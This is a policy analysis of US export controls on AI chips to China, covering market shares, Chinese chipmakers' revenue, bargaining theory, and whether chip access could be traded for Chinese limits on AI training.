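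The 2022 controls don't appear to have quickly ended Chinese reliance on Nvidia's accelerators. Bernstein, an investment research firm, put Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market at 66% in 2024, as Tom's Hardware reports. Sales of the H20 to Chinese customers brought Nvidia $12–15 billion that year, according to Brookings, at least as much as Huawei expects to earn from all its AI chips in 2026. So for two years Washington withheld Nvidia's best chips but allowed sales of a weaker one, and Nvidia kept most of the Chinese market.

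Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell sharply after Washington stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and Beijing turned against the chip a few months later. TrendForce puts the foreign share of China's AI server market at 34% in 2025 and expects 21% in 2026, according to *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026). The two governments acted so close together that market shares can't show which did more damage to Nvidia.

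The best precedent for what Beijing would have done without US chip controls is its treatment of foreign payment cards. In the early 2000s, according to Brookings, Chinese authorities refused to let Visa and Mastercard process domestic payments, although both had better networks than the local operator, China UnionPay. China lost a World Trade Organization case over this in 2012 and promised to open the market, but it did not license Mastercard until 2020. Mastercard processed its first domestic payment in 2024. Visa was still waiting in 2026. Chinese officials accepted years of worse service to build a national champion, though no American export control had provoked them.

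The comparison with payment cards has limits. Merchants could manage with a clumsy card network, but a lab without enough chips cannot train its model. Beijing also let Nvidia dominate its AI market for years before 2022, which it probably would not have done if it had meant to treat accelerators like payment cards. Without controls, the state would most likely have funded Chinese accelerators, Huawei would have kept making them in Taiwan, and most Chinese labs would have ignored them. Nobody can say how long that would have lasted once AI became central to national policy after 2022, or whether Huawei, with unrestricted access to TSMC and Korean memory, would now be a stronger rival to Nvidia than the one the controls are supposed to have created.

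### What the chipmakers earn

Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI processors in 2026, 60% more than the year before, according to unnamed people who spoke to the Financial Times. Ben's Bites' *Huawei expects AI chip revenue to hit ~$12B in 2026* reports that the forecast is based on orders Huawei had already received from Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and others. It would give Huawei more than half of the $21 billion that Morgan Stanley expects all Chinese suppliers to take in that year, according to Tom's Hardware. Nvidia's revenue in the quarter that ended in October was $115.8 billion, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*, more than nine times what Huawei expects from AI processors in all of 2026.

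Cambricon, which sells only a fraction as much, has grown faster. In August 2025, four months after the H20 ban, Fortune (2025) reported that Cambricon's revenue had surged 4,300%. These accounts must mostly cover the time before Beijing turned against the H20, so they are good evidence that Chinese buyers were already switching. But Cambricon must have started with very little revenue to grow 44-fold.

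The growth since then is less remarkable. Cambricon's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was a record 3.53 billion yuan, up 104% from a year earlier, according to Yicai Global's *Cambricon Announces Record Third-Quarter Results Amid AI Boom* (2026). Over roughly the same months Nvidia's revenue rose 103%, and licensed sales of H200-generation chips to China were only about 2% of that revenue. Worldwide demand for AI chips was doubling sales for companies with chips to sell on both sides of the controls. Huang's worry that losing China would deprive American research of funding also looks weak given Nvidia's quarterly profit of $65.3 billion.

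Protection seems to have been profitable. Cambricon kept 39% of its revenue as net profit in the first nine months of 2026, according to the Chinese financial outlet Yicai. It aims for at least 100 billion yuan in total revenue from 2026 to 2028. If its fourth quarter matches its third, it will end 2026 at about 13 billion yuan, and would then have to average more than three times that per year in 2027 and 2028. Its shares fell 37% between their June peak and 23 October, so investors may doubt that it will meet the target. MetaX, a smaller listed designer, expects its nine-month revenue to have at least doubled.

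Hygon's revenue rose 58% in the same nine months. The company attributes part of the growth to a shift from policy-driven to market-driven demand for Chinese chips, according to Global Times' *China's semiconductor companies report strong earnings in first 9 months* (2026). That shift would support the dependence theory, since customers who prefer Chinese chips will not come back to Nvidia. But Beijing steers buyers to domestic chips, so Hygon's customers are not choosing freely. Their preference will be clear only if Beijing lets them buy Nvidia's chips in quantity.

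### Beijing's refusal and the demand that remains

Washington can't make China dependent on chips that Beijing won't let in. Huang and the officials who wanted Chinese developers to depend on US chips assumed that licences would lead to sales, but Beijing has admitted only a small share of the H200s that BIS licensed. Officials who describe sales as a way to create dependence also give Beijing a reason to block the chips.

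Brookings, by contrast, argues that the controls have already used up the leverage. On its account, Beijing learned from the H20 that Washington would change the rules as soon as Chinese companies had learned to use a chip well, so it no longer regards American chip firms as reliable suppliers. This may be right about the past, but it gives little support to selling now, because another licence will not make Beijing rely on Nvidia if it has already decided not to. Brookings expects no return to the old position and calls only for Washington to avoid losing customers in other countries.

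Beijing's refusal supports the dependence theory in one respect. The analyst Paul Triolo, quoted by Brookings, writes that large H200 purchases could slow the adoption of Chinese alternatives and weaken the incentive to adapt software to them. If Chinese officials reason this way, they believe that imports would displace Chinese chips, which the Institute for Progress denies. Both could be right if the institute is describing Huawei's factories in 2026 and the officials are thinking about Chinese software in 2030.

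China also has the kind of domestic allies Hirschman described. Chinese companies' demand for processors seems to have contributed to the easing in July 2026. When Washington restricted remote access in November, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. So far these companies have won exceptions for training but have not changed the policy.

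Lau's complaint fits the evidence from unofficial markets, where dealers ask about four times what Nvidia planned to charge. The Indian Express describes a study that found numerical patterns in the published parameters of leading Chinese models, which suggest that developers trained them on banned Blackwell chips. Firms would not pay so much and risk American sanctions if they had found Huawei's chips an adequate substitute for training. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* quotes Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, as saying that stopping further export controls is "very important for China".

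This supports the scarcity theory's premise that extra chips are worth a lot to Chinese companies, but it does not show that Beijing would make concessions on AI risk to get them. Unofficial supply also makes it harder to choose between the theories, because a lab that trains on smuggled or rented Blackwells is less short of computing power and keeps using Nvidia's software. Renting suits the dependence theory better than selling does, because a data centre's owner can cut off a tenant in a day, whereas chips already sold to China can't be recalled.

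### What would count against each theory

If Beijing admits the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, the effect on Huawei's sales would be the nearest thing to an experiment. If Huawei then has to cut its prices or leaves chips unsold, the claim that American chips only add to China's supply would be wrong, and the scarcity theory could no longer rest on it. If Huawei still sells everything it makes at higher prices, the H200s will have displaced none of its sales in the short run. Advocates of sales could reply that the effect works through software and takes years, but they would then need to show that labs with H200s slowed their work on Ascend.

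Unofficial H200 prices offer another test of the scarcity theory. If they fall to Nvidia's planned price while Beijing keeps out the chips stocked in Hong Kong and US enforcement stays tight, Chinese firms no longer feel the shortage and the theory's premise no longer holds. A collapse in demand for AI services would also lower prices, so the test works only while use of Chinese models keeps growing.

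A Chinese refusal of chips under a multi-year supply guarantee written into American law would be the strongest evidence against the dependence theory. Brookings and ITIF blame unpredictable American rules for driving China away, so a guarantee should bring some buyers back. If Beijing still refused, the payment-card precedent would be the better explanation, and Washington would have lost little leverage by withholding chips that it could have kept by selling them. If Beijing accepted and Chinese labs delayed their move to Ascend, Huang would have been right about how to keep them, and the Institute for Progress would have been wrong to expect Beijing to protect Huawei just as much whatever Washington did.

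## Whether a deal must come early

Even a long-term guarantee of American chips would be worth little to China if it soon stopped needing them. That is why some people think a chips-for-cooperation deal must come early or not at all. Their argument has five steps:

1. The chips Washington can offer are losing value to China as Chinese firms make more of their own.
2. Both governments know this.
3. China gains by waiting, because it needs the chips less every year.
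4. The United States should therefore trade now, while the chips still buy something.
5. Once the chips are worth less to Beijing than the concession would cost it, no deal remains.

### Testing the argument

Based on Epoch AI's forecasts, a fixed offer of chips will lose little of its value by 2028 but most of it by 2030. Washington can also raise the value of its offer in the meantime, as it did in November 2026 by restricting chip rentals.

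Neither government can be sure how fast the controls are losing their bargaining value. Beijing can find out CXMT's memory yields, while Washington has to guess, and the US Commerce Department's estimate of Huawei's 2025 output was about a quarter of what Huawei shipped. American officials also give different impressions. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that the Chinese were "probably many years behind" in chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The same day, President Trump said that China already makes chips and would make its own if America stopped selling, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). If Washington thinks its leverage will last ten years and Beijing thinks it will last three, Washington will ask for more than Beijing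 will concede.

Waiting is also less attractive to China than the argument assumes. Suppose the chips are worth ten units to Beijing today and six in two years, and that Beijing would lose four by accepting the training limit Washington wants. A deal today leaves Beijing six units better off, and a deal in two years can't do better than that even if Washington asks for nothing in return. But if Beijing would lose eight units by accepting the limit, it gains only two from a deal today, so it should wait if it expects Washington to settle later for terms that reduce Beijing's gain by less than four.

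Beijing has some reason to expect that. Washington licensed the H20 and then the H200 without any concession on AI in return. But the November rule added new curbs. *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, describes officials in Beijing who blame those curbs on divisions within the administration and so want to stay close to Trump. Whether Beijing gains by waiting depends on which faction wins.

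Chips traded now would also do the United States the most harm. A million H200s would help Chinese AI most while chips are scarcest, which is why Beijing would concede the most for them then. In a pure race, any gain in China's position is an equal loss for the United States. So if a chip loses half its value to Beijing, it also does half as much harm to Washington, which could offer roughly twice as many for the same concession. But a bigger offer works only if Beijing lets the chips in, and in 2026 it kept most of the H200s out.

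The last step assumes that the concession is all or nothing. That may be true of admitting American inspectors to data centres, but a ceiling on training can be higher or lower, and incident reporting can cover more or fewer events. As the chips lose value, the US can still trade access to them for a looser limit, so the deal shrinks rather than disappearing.

China may never have been willing to make some concessions in exchange for chips. In *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a China Focus student prize essay, Charlie Andrade borrows three conditions for economic leverage from the political scientist William Norris. The side applying pressure must need the trade less than its target does, the target must have no substitute, and the demand must be small enough for the target to accept. American accelerators meet the first two conditions for training, at least until 2028. If Beijing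 considers catching up vital to its survival, a permanent cap on Chinese AI would fail the third, however many H200s the US offered.

### The commitment problem

Two governments may want the same bargain and still not make it, because one of them will later have the power or motive to break it. The political scientist James Fearon analysed this commitment problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War is costly, so there should always be some settlement that both sides prefer to fighting, and Fearon asked why states sometimes fail to reach one. One of his answers is that a state growing stronger can promise to be moderate later, but nobody can hold it to that promise once it is strong, so a declining rival may prefer to attack now.

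Robert Powell generalised the point in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). Bargaining breaks down when power shifts rapidly by more than the two sides save by not fighting. The rising side would have to compensate its rival in advance for all the rival's coming losses, and it doesn't have enough to give.

In the chip dispute, the equivalent of attacking is keeping the controls tight while they still hurt China. China is the rising side because its outside option improves as its memory makers expand. Suppose it accepts a limit on AI training in 2027 in return for a million H200s. By 2030 it may hardly need American chips, and Washington can't recall those already delivered. Beijing would then have little reason to keep to the limit except its reputation and whatever fear of AI led it to negotiate.

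China can't be sure that American promises will last, either. Washington stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025, and three months later promised to allow them again. Its November 2026 rule could take away rented computing capacity that Chinese labs were counting on within one quarter.

The Straits Times reports that Trump told Xi in Shenzhen there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Trump has two years left in office. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects Democrats in the Congress that convenes in January 2027 to press for strict controls on high-end chips.

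The two governments' record on simpler promises is not encouraging. In November 2025 Washington announced that China would effectively eliminate its export controls on rare earths. In May 2026 it announced that China would address American concerns about shortages of the same minerals. In September the two governments were still working to return shipments to "appropriate levels", according to the White House text reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Beijing has tied larger farm purchases to American tariff cuts, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026). A secret training run is much harder to see than shiploads of minerals or soybeans, which anyone can count.

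The part of the trade truce that has lasted consists of suspensions. On 10 November China extended its suspension of an additional 24% tariff on American goods by two months, while keeping a 10% tariff in force. At the next deadline, 10 January 2027, each government could reimpose the measure it has suspended. Washington could likewise suspend chip controls for a few months at a time instead of repealing them.

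### Comparing the possible offers

A training limit has to last for years, so a good offer would be something that stays valuable that long and that Washington can stop supplying if China cheats. Few of the available offers meet both conditions.

| Offer | How long it keeps its value | What Washington can take back | Who else must cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One batch of H200s | Until about 2028 | Only servicing and software updates | Beijing, which limits imports |
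| Staged deliveries of accelerators | Until about 2028, or longer if the deliveries grow | Every delivery not yet made | Beijing |
| Rented computing | As long as Nvidia's best chips stay well ahead of Huawei's | Nearly all of it, within months | The host country, if the data centre is abroad |
| HBM | Until Chinese memory makers can supply Huawei | Future shipments, but not stockpiles | Samsung and SK Hynix, which are short of memory |
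| Foreign foundry capacity | Probably gains value until at least 2028 | Future orders, but not stockpiles | TSMC |
| Chipmaking machines | Many years | Mainly parts and servicing | The Dutch and Japanese governments |

Rented computing is the easiest concession to withdraw, because Washington can license it for a year and then decline to renew. Washington has been able to offer this concession only since the November 2026 rule restricted renting. Data centre operators know how much computing each customer uses, which would give Washington a rough check on training.

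But renting has drawbacks for both sides. A Chinese lab would have to keep its models and data on machines that a foreign company controls and Washington could order shut off. The rule is also interim, with public comments open until 19 January 2027, and a court might strike down part of it. According to KJZZ, Trump said on 20 November that he would not let American companies build data centres abroad. If he means it, most American capacity for rent will be in the United States, where Chinese labs would feel most exposed.

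China reportedly asked for HBM in the trade talks of August 2025, and no other concession today would raise its output of accelerators more. Washington could release HBM month by month, but China would keep every Ascend chip made with it, and the sales would reduce the value of later chip offers. For example, if extra memory allowed Huawei to make two million H100e in 2028 instead of one million, a million H200s would add 50% to its output rather than 100%. On a logarithmic scale, they would be worth a little under 60% as much.

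Chipmaking machines are the hardest offer to fit into a long agreement, because China would receive them once while the United States would depend on Beijing to keep its promise every year. If China broke the deal, Washington would need the Dutch to stop servicing the machines.

Washington could also offer just a promise not to tighten the controls further. That would give China no additional chips, and Beijing badly wants the run of new restrictions to stop. But the president can't speak for Congress, so without legislation he could promise restraint only by the executive branch.

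### A staged deal in numbers

Suppose China accepts a limit on training that hurts its AI developers as much as losing a fifth of their computing power would. If value grows with the logarithm of supply, a delivery that increases supply by a quarter exactly offsets this loss, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. Suppose also that the United States offers a million H200s in four equal deliveries, one a year from 2027.

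The table uses Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output in 2028 and the middle of Epoch's optimistic range for 2030. The figures for 2027 and 2029 are assumptions. For simplicity, the calculation counts each chip only in the year it arrives and leaves out other Chinese supply.

| Year | Huawei's output (million H100e) | Increase from 250,000 H200s | Delivery needed to add 25% (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
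| 2027 | 1 | 25% | 0.25 |
| 2028 | 1 | 25% | 0.25 |
| 2029 | 4 | 6% | 1 |
| 2030 | 15 | 1.7% | 3.75 |

Beijing breaks even for the first two years of the deal. In 2029 the delivery makes up for only about a quarter of what Beijing loses under the limit, which gives it a strong reason to leave. To keep Beijing in the deal, Washington would have to ship 5.25 million H100e over the four years instead of one million. Washington could find the chips, since even the 3.75 million due in 2030 is less than 4% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. Beijing is more likely to be the obstacle. It kept 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong in 2026, when Huawei could not fill its orders, so it is unlikely to admit six times as much computing power in 2030.

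A single batch of a million chips in 2027 would be worth more at the start. It would double supply that year, enough to make about three years of the limit worthwhile for Beijing. But Beijing could drop the limit soon after the last chips arrived and keep the whole benefit.

Delivering the chips in stages limits how much either side can lose. If Washington delivers first each year, it risks 250,000 chips, and if China complies first, it risks a year of slower research. Quarterly deliveries of 62,500 chips, each following an inspection, would cut both risks to a quarter. The deal should also have no fixed end. With a fixed end, Washington would have no reason to make the final delivery once China had complied for the last time. Beijing would foresee this and stop complying a quarter earlier, which would remove Washington's reason to make the delivery before that, and so on back to the start.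 An agreement that both sides can keep renewing avoids this, at least while the chips are still worth having.

A deal would depend on inspections. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, Chris McGuire, who led American AI policy towards China on Joe Biden's National Security Council, says he thinks that no limit on Chinese AI could be verified. Miles Brundage and Grace Werner are more hopeful. In *America First Meets Safety First* (2025), they suggest tracking the use of computing power and cite the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear tests at each other's sites. But a training run, unlike an underground nuclear explosion, doesn't produce tremors that can be detected thousands of kilometres away, so inspectors would need access to data centres, including any that China had not declared.

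### What Washington got for the H200

Trump's decision in December 2025 to allow H200 sales is the closest the US has come to testing chips as a bargaining tool. About five weeks earlier, he had made a trade deal with Xi in South Korea. The Chinese commitments in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) include halting the flow of fentanyl ingredients, lifting export controls on rare earths and ending retaliation against American chipmakers, none of which concerns AI risk.

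In return for licensing H200 sales to China, Washington took a 25% charge, which would come to about $600 million on Nvidia's licensed sales there in the quarter to October 2026. The conditions that BIS attached in January bind exporters and Chinese companies, and BIS asked the Chinese government for nothing. The two leaders could have had a private understanding, but Beijing would presumably have let in more of the chips if it had made concessions for them.

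No concession followed at the next summit, in Beijing in May 2026, either. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) lists an initial order for 200 Boeing aircraft and at least $17 billion a year in purchases of American farm goods, but does not mention AI or chips.

Washington apparently asked only for a fee in return for H200s, not for cooperation on AI, so the outcome doesn't prove that chips can't be traded for cooperation. But it will now be harder for Washington to demand a limit on training in exchange for the same chip. Beijing's import limits also suggest that it would not have conceded much for H200s. Offering HBM would be a fairer test, but Washington has not done so.

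### The AI talks of 2026

AI came up at the May meeting in Beijing, although the White House left it out of its summary. Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" to keep AI models out of the hands of non-state actors, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Shanghai's Fudan University (2026) said the meeting helped bring AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic dialogue.

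The next talks took place in September alongside trade negotiations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). A few days later Xi visited Washington. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese list of results, which does not include chips. The seventh item sets up an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for AI incidents.

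The White House described the dialogue in almost the same words, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Both texts commit the two countries to talk and to set up the channel, but neither government accepted a limit on its AI. The passages on AI contain nothing about export controls.

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). VOA pointed out that he did not say whether the incident channel was working.

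Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xinhua reported that Xi appealed more generally for preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control. Back in Washington, Trump announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither government had explained how the military agreement would work.

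Talks did follow by December, at least between the leaders. It is unclear whether experts also met under the new dialogue, because the accounts of Shenzhen cover only what the leaders pledged. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

The Shenzhen agreement came days after Washington restricted rented chips and Beijing threatened to retaliate. Beijing was therefore willing to make a modest pledge on AI without Washington easing chip controls, even right after Washington tightened them. But Beijing gave up little by making the pledge, and the two governments had arranged the meeting well before the new rule.

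The same American officials now handle trade, AI and chips. Bessent negotiates on trade and speaks for the AI dialogue, and his department helped write the rule on rented chips, according to BIS. He could link chip controls to AI limits without setting up a new process. He could just as easily loosen the controls in exchange for rare earths or soybean purchases, which Washington has asked for more persistently than AI limits.

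### Proposals for a deal

Not all advocates of an AI agreement with China want to trade chips for it. Brundage and Werner argue that the controls only delay when China has very powerful AI, so the United States should cooperate on shared dangers while it competes. In return for joint guardrails, they would reassure Beijing that Washington does not mean to use AI to undermine Communist Party rule. Writing in April 2025, they also saw an opportunity for a deal before Beijing fully mobilised its industry for AI, but the two governments did not set up a regular dialogue until 17 months later.

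Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) is closer to an exchange. It proposes that the United States and its allies form a group whose members would regulate advanced AI at home, share its benefits and stop non-members from undercutting them. Goldstein and Salib favour threatening to restrict trade. That threat would remain useful after Huawei had caught up, because China's sales to America far exceed its chip purchases, but China can respond with its own controls on minerals.

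McGuire opposes trading chips for safety. He expects Beijing to use talks on AI to get the controls lifted. He cites the only such meeting under Biden, in 2024, when the United States sent technical experts and China sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. He thinks Beijing will refuse serious limits as long as it believes it can catch up. He therefore argues that Washington should close every gap in the controls, widen its lead from about eight months to 18 or 24, and keep export controls out of the dialogue. In his view, China would then have reason to accept limits, because it would want limits on American AI too.

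In this plan, Washington's leverage comes from its lead in AI models, and chip controls matter because they extend that lead. Washington would eventually offer restraint on its own models. The offer would become more valuable as Beijing grew more afraid of American AI, whatever Huawei produced in the meantime. Selling chips early would weaken that offer.

McGuire's plan addresses China's side of the commitment problem but worsens America's. He expects China to keep its word because it would fear detection and reprisal by a country with better AI. But the stronger the United States becomes, the less China can rely on American promises. By Powell's logic, a large and rapid shift in America's favour could also prevent a bargain. Brundage and Werner fear that if Chinese leaders saw American AI as a threat to their rule, they might cut corners on safety, speed up plans to invade Taiwan or attack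 the chip supply.

The Cold War precedents for McGuire's approach are mixed. He notes that Washington and Moscow signed the Hotline Agreement and the Limited Test Ban Treaty in 1963, nine months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, when the Soviet Union was still far behind in nuclear weapons. But the first limits on long-range missiles, the SALT I agreements of 1972, came only after the Soviet Union had caught up in the number of land-based missiles. A country may find it easier to accept a limit that doesn't fix it in second place, and the Global Times commentary objected that American proposals would do that to China. If Beijing thinks this way, a deal could become easier as the gap closes, just as the chips lose their bargaining value.

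McGuire also predicted that the 2024 agreement to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons would not be followed by similar agreements in other military fields. The Shenzhen agreement appears to prove him wrong, but neither side has defined a major military operation or what it means to involve a human, so perhaps neither has given anything up.

Chatham House doubts that any single control will last long enough to be the basis for a bargain. It proposes combining thresholds on computing power for training, limits on who may use advanced models and for what, and identity checks on cloud customers, all agreed with allies. Chinese firms would find it harder to get around all of these than any one of them. Washington's leverage would also depend less on Huawei's output, but allies would have to trust American policy, which Chatham House describes as erratic.

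### If AI advances quickly

The value of a chip offer in 2030 hardly matters if the most dangerous AI systems arrive before 2028. Yet people who argue for an early deal usually focus on 2030, when Huawei may be making millions of chips. McGuire writes that AI models are doubling in capability every four months. At that rate, an eight-month lead means a fourfold difference in capability, and a lead of 18 to 24 months means a 23- to 64-fold difference.

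On this view, a deal is urgent because of the AI itself, not because of Huawei. If the critical period ended in late 2028, an agreement signed at the start of 2027 would cover nearly two years of it, and one signed a year later would cover less than one. Applying pressure first would also have little time to work, since Washington would have to tighten the controls, wait for the lead to grow and then negotiate, all within the same two years.

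Quick progress would also make a chip deal matter more to both sides, because H200s delivered in 2027 would be running in Chinese data centres throughout the critical period. Washington would lose more by supplying them, and Beijing would concede more to get them. Staged deliveries or rented computing would suit this case better than a single batch, because Washington could still cut off supply when it most needed China to comply.

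Andrade gives another reason to act early. He counts perhaps two dozen organisations at the leading edge of AI in both countries, few enough for governments to summon their chief executives by name. As companies release strong open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, a rule that binds those organisations will cover less of the danger. A deal signed in 2030 might achieve little even if American chips were still very valuable to China.
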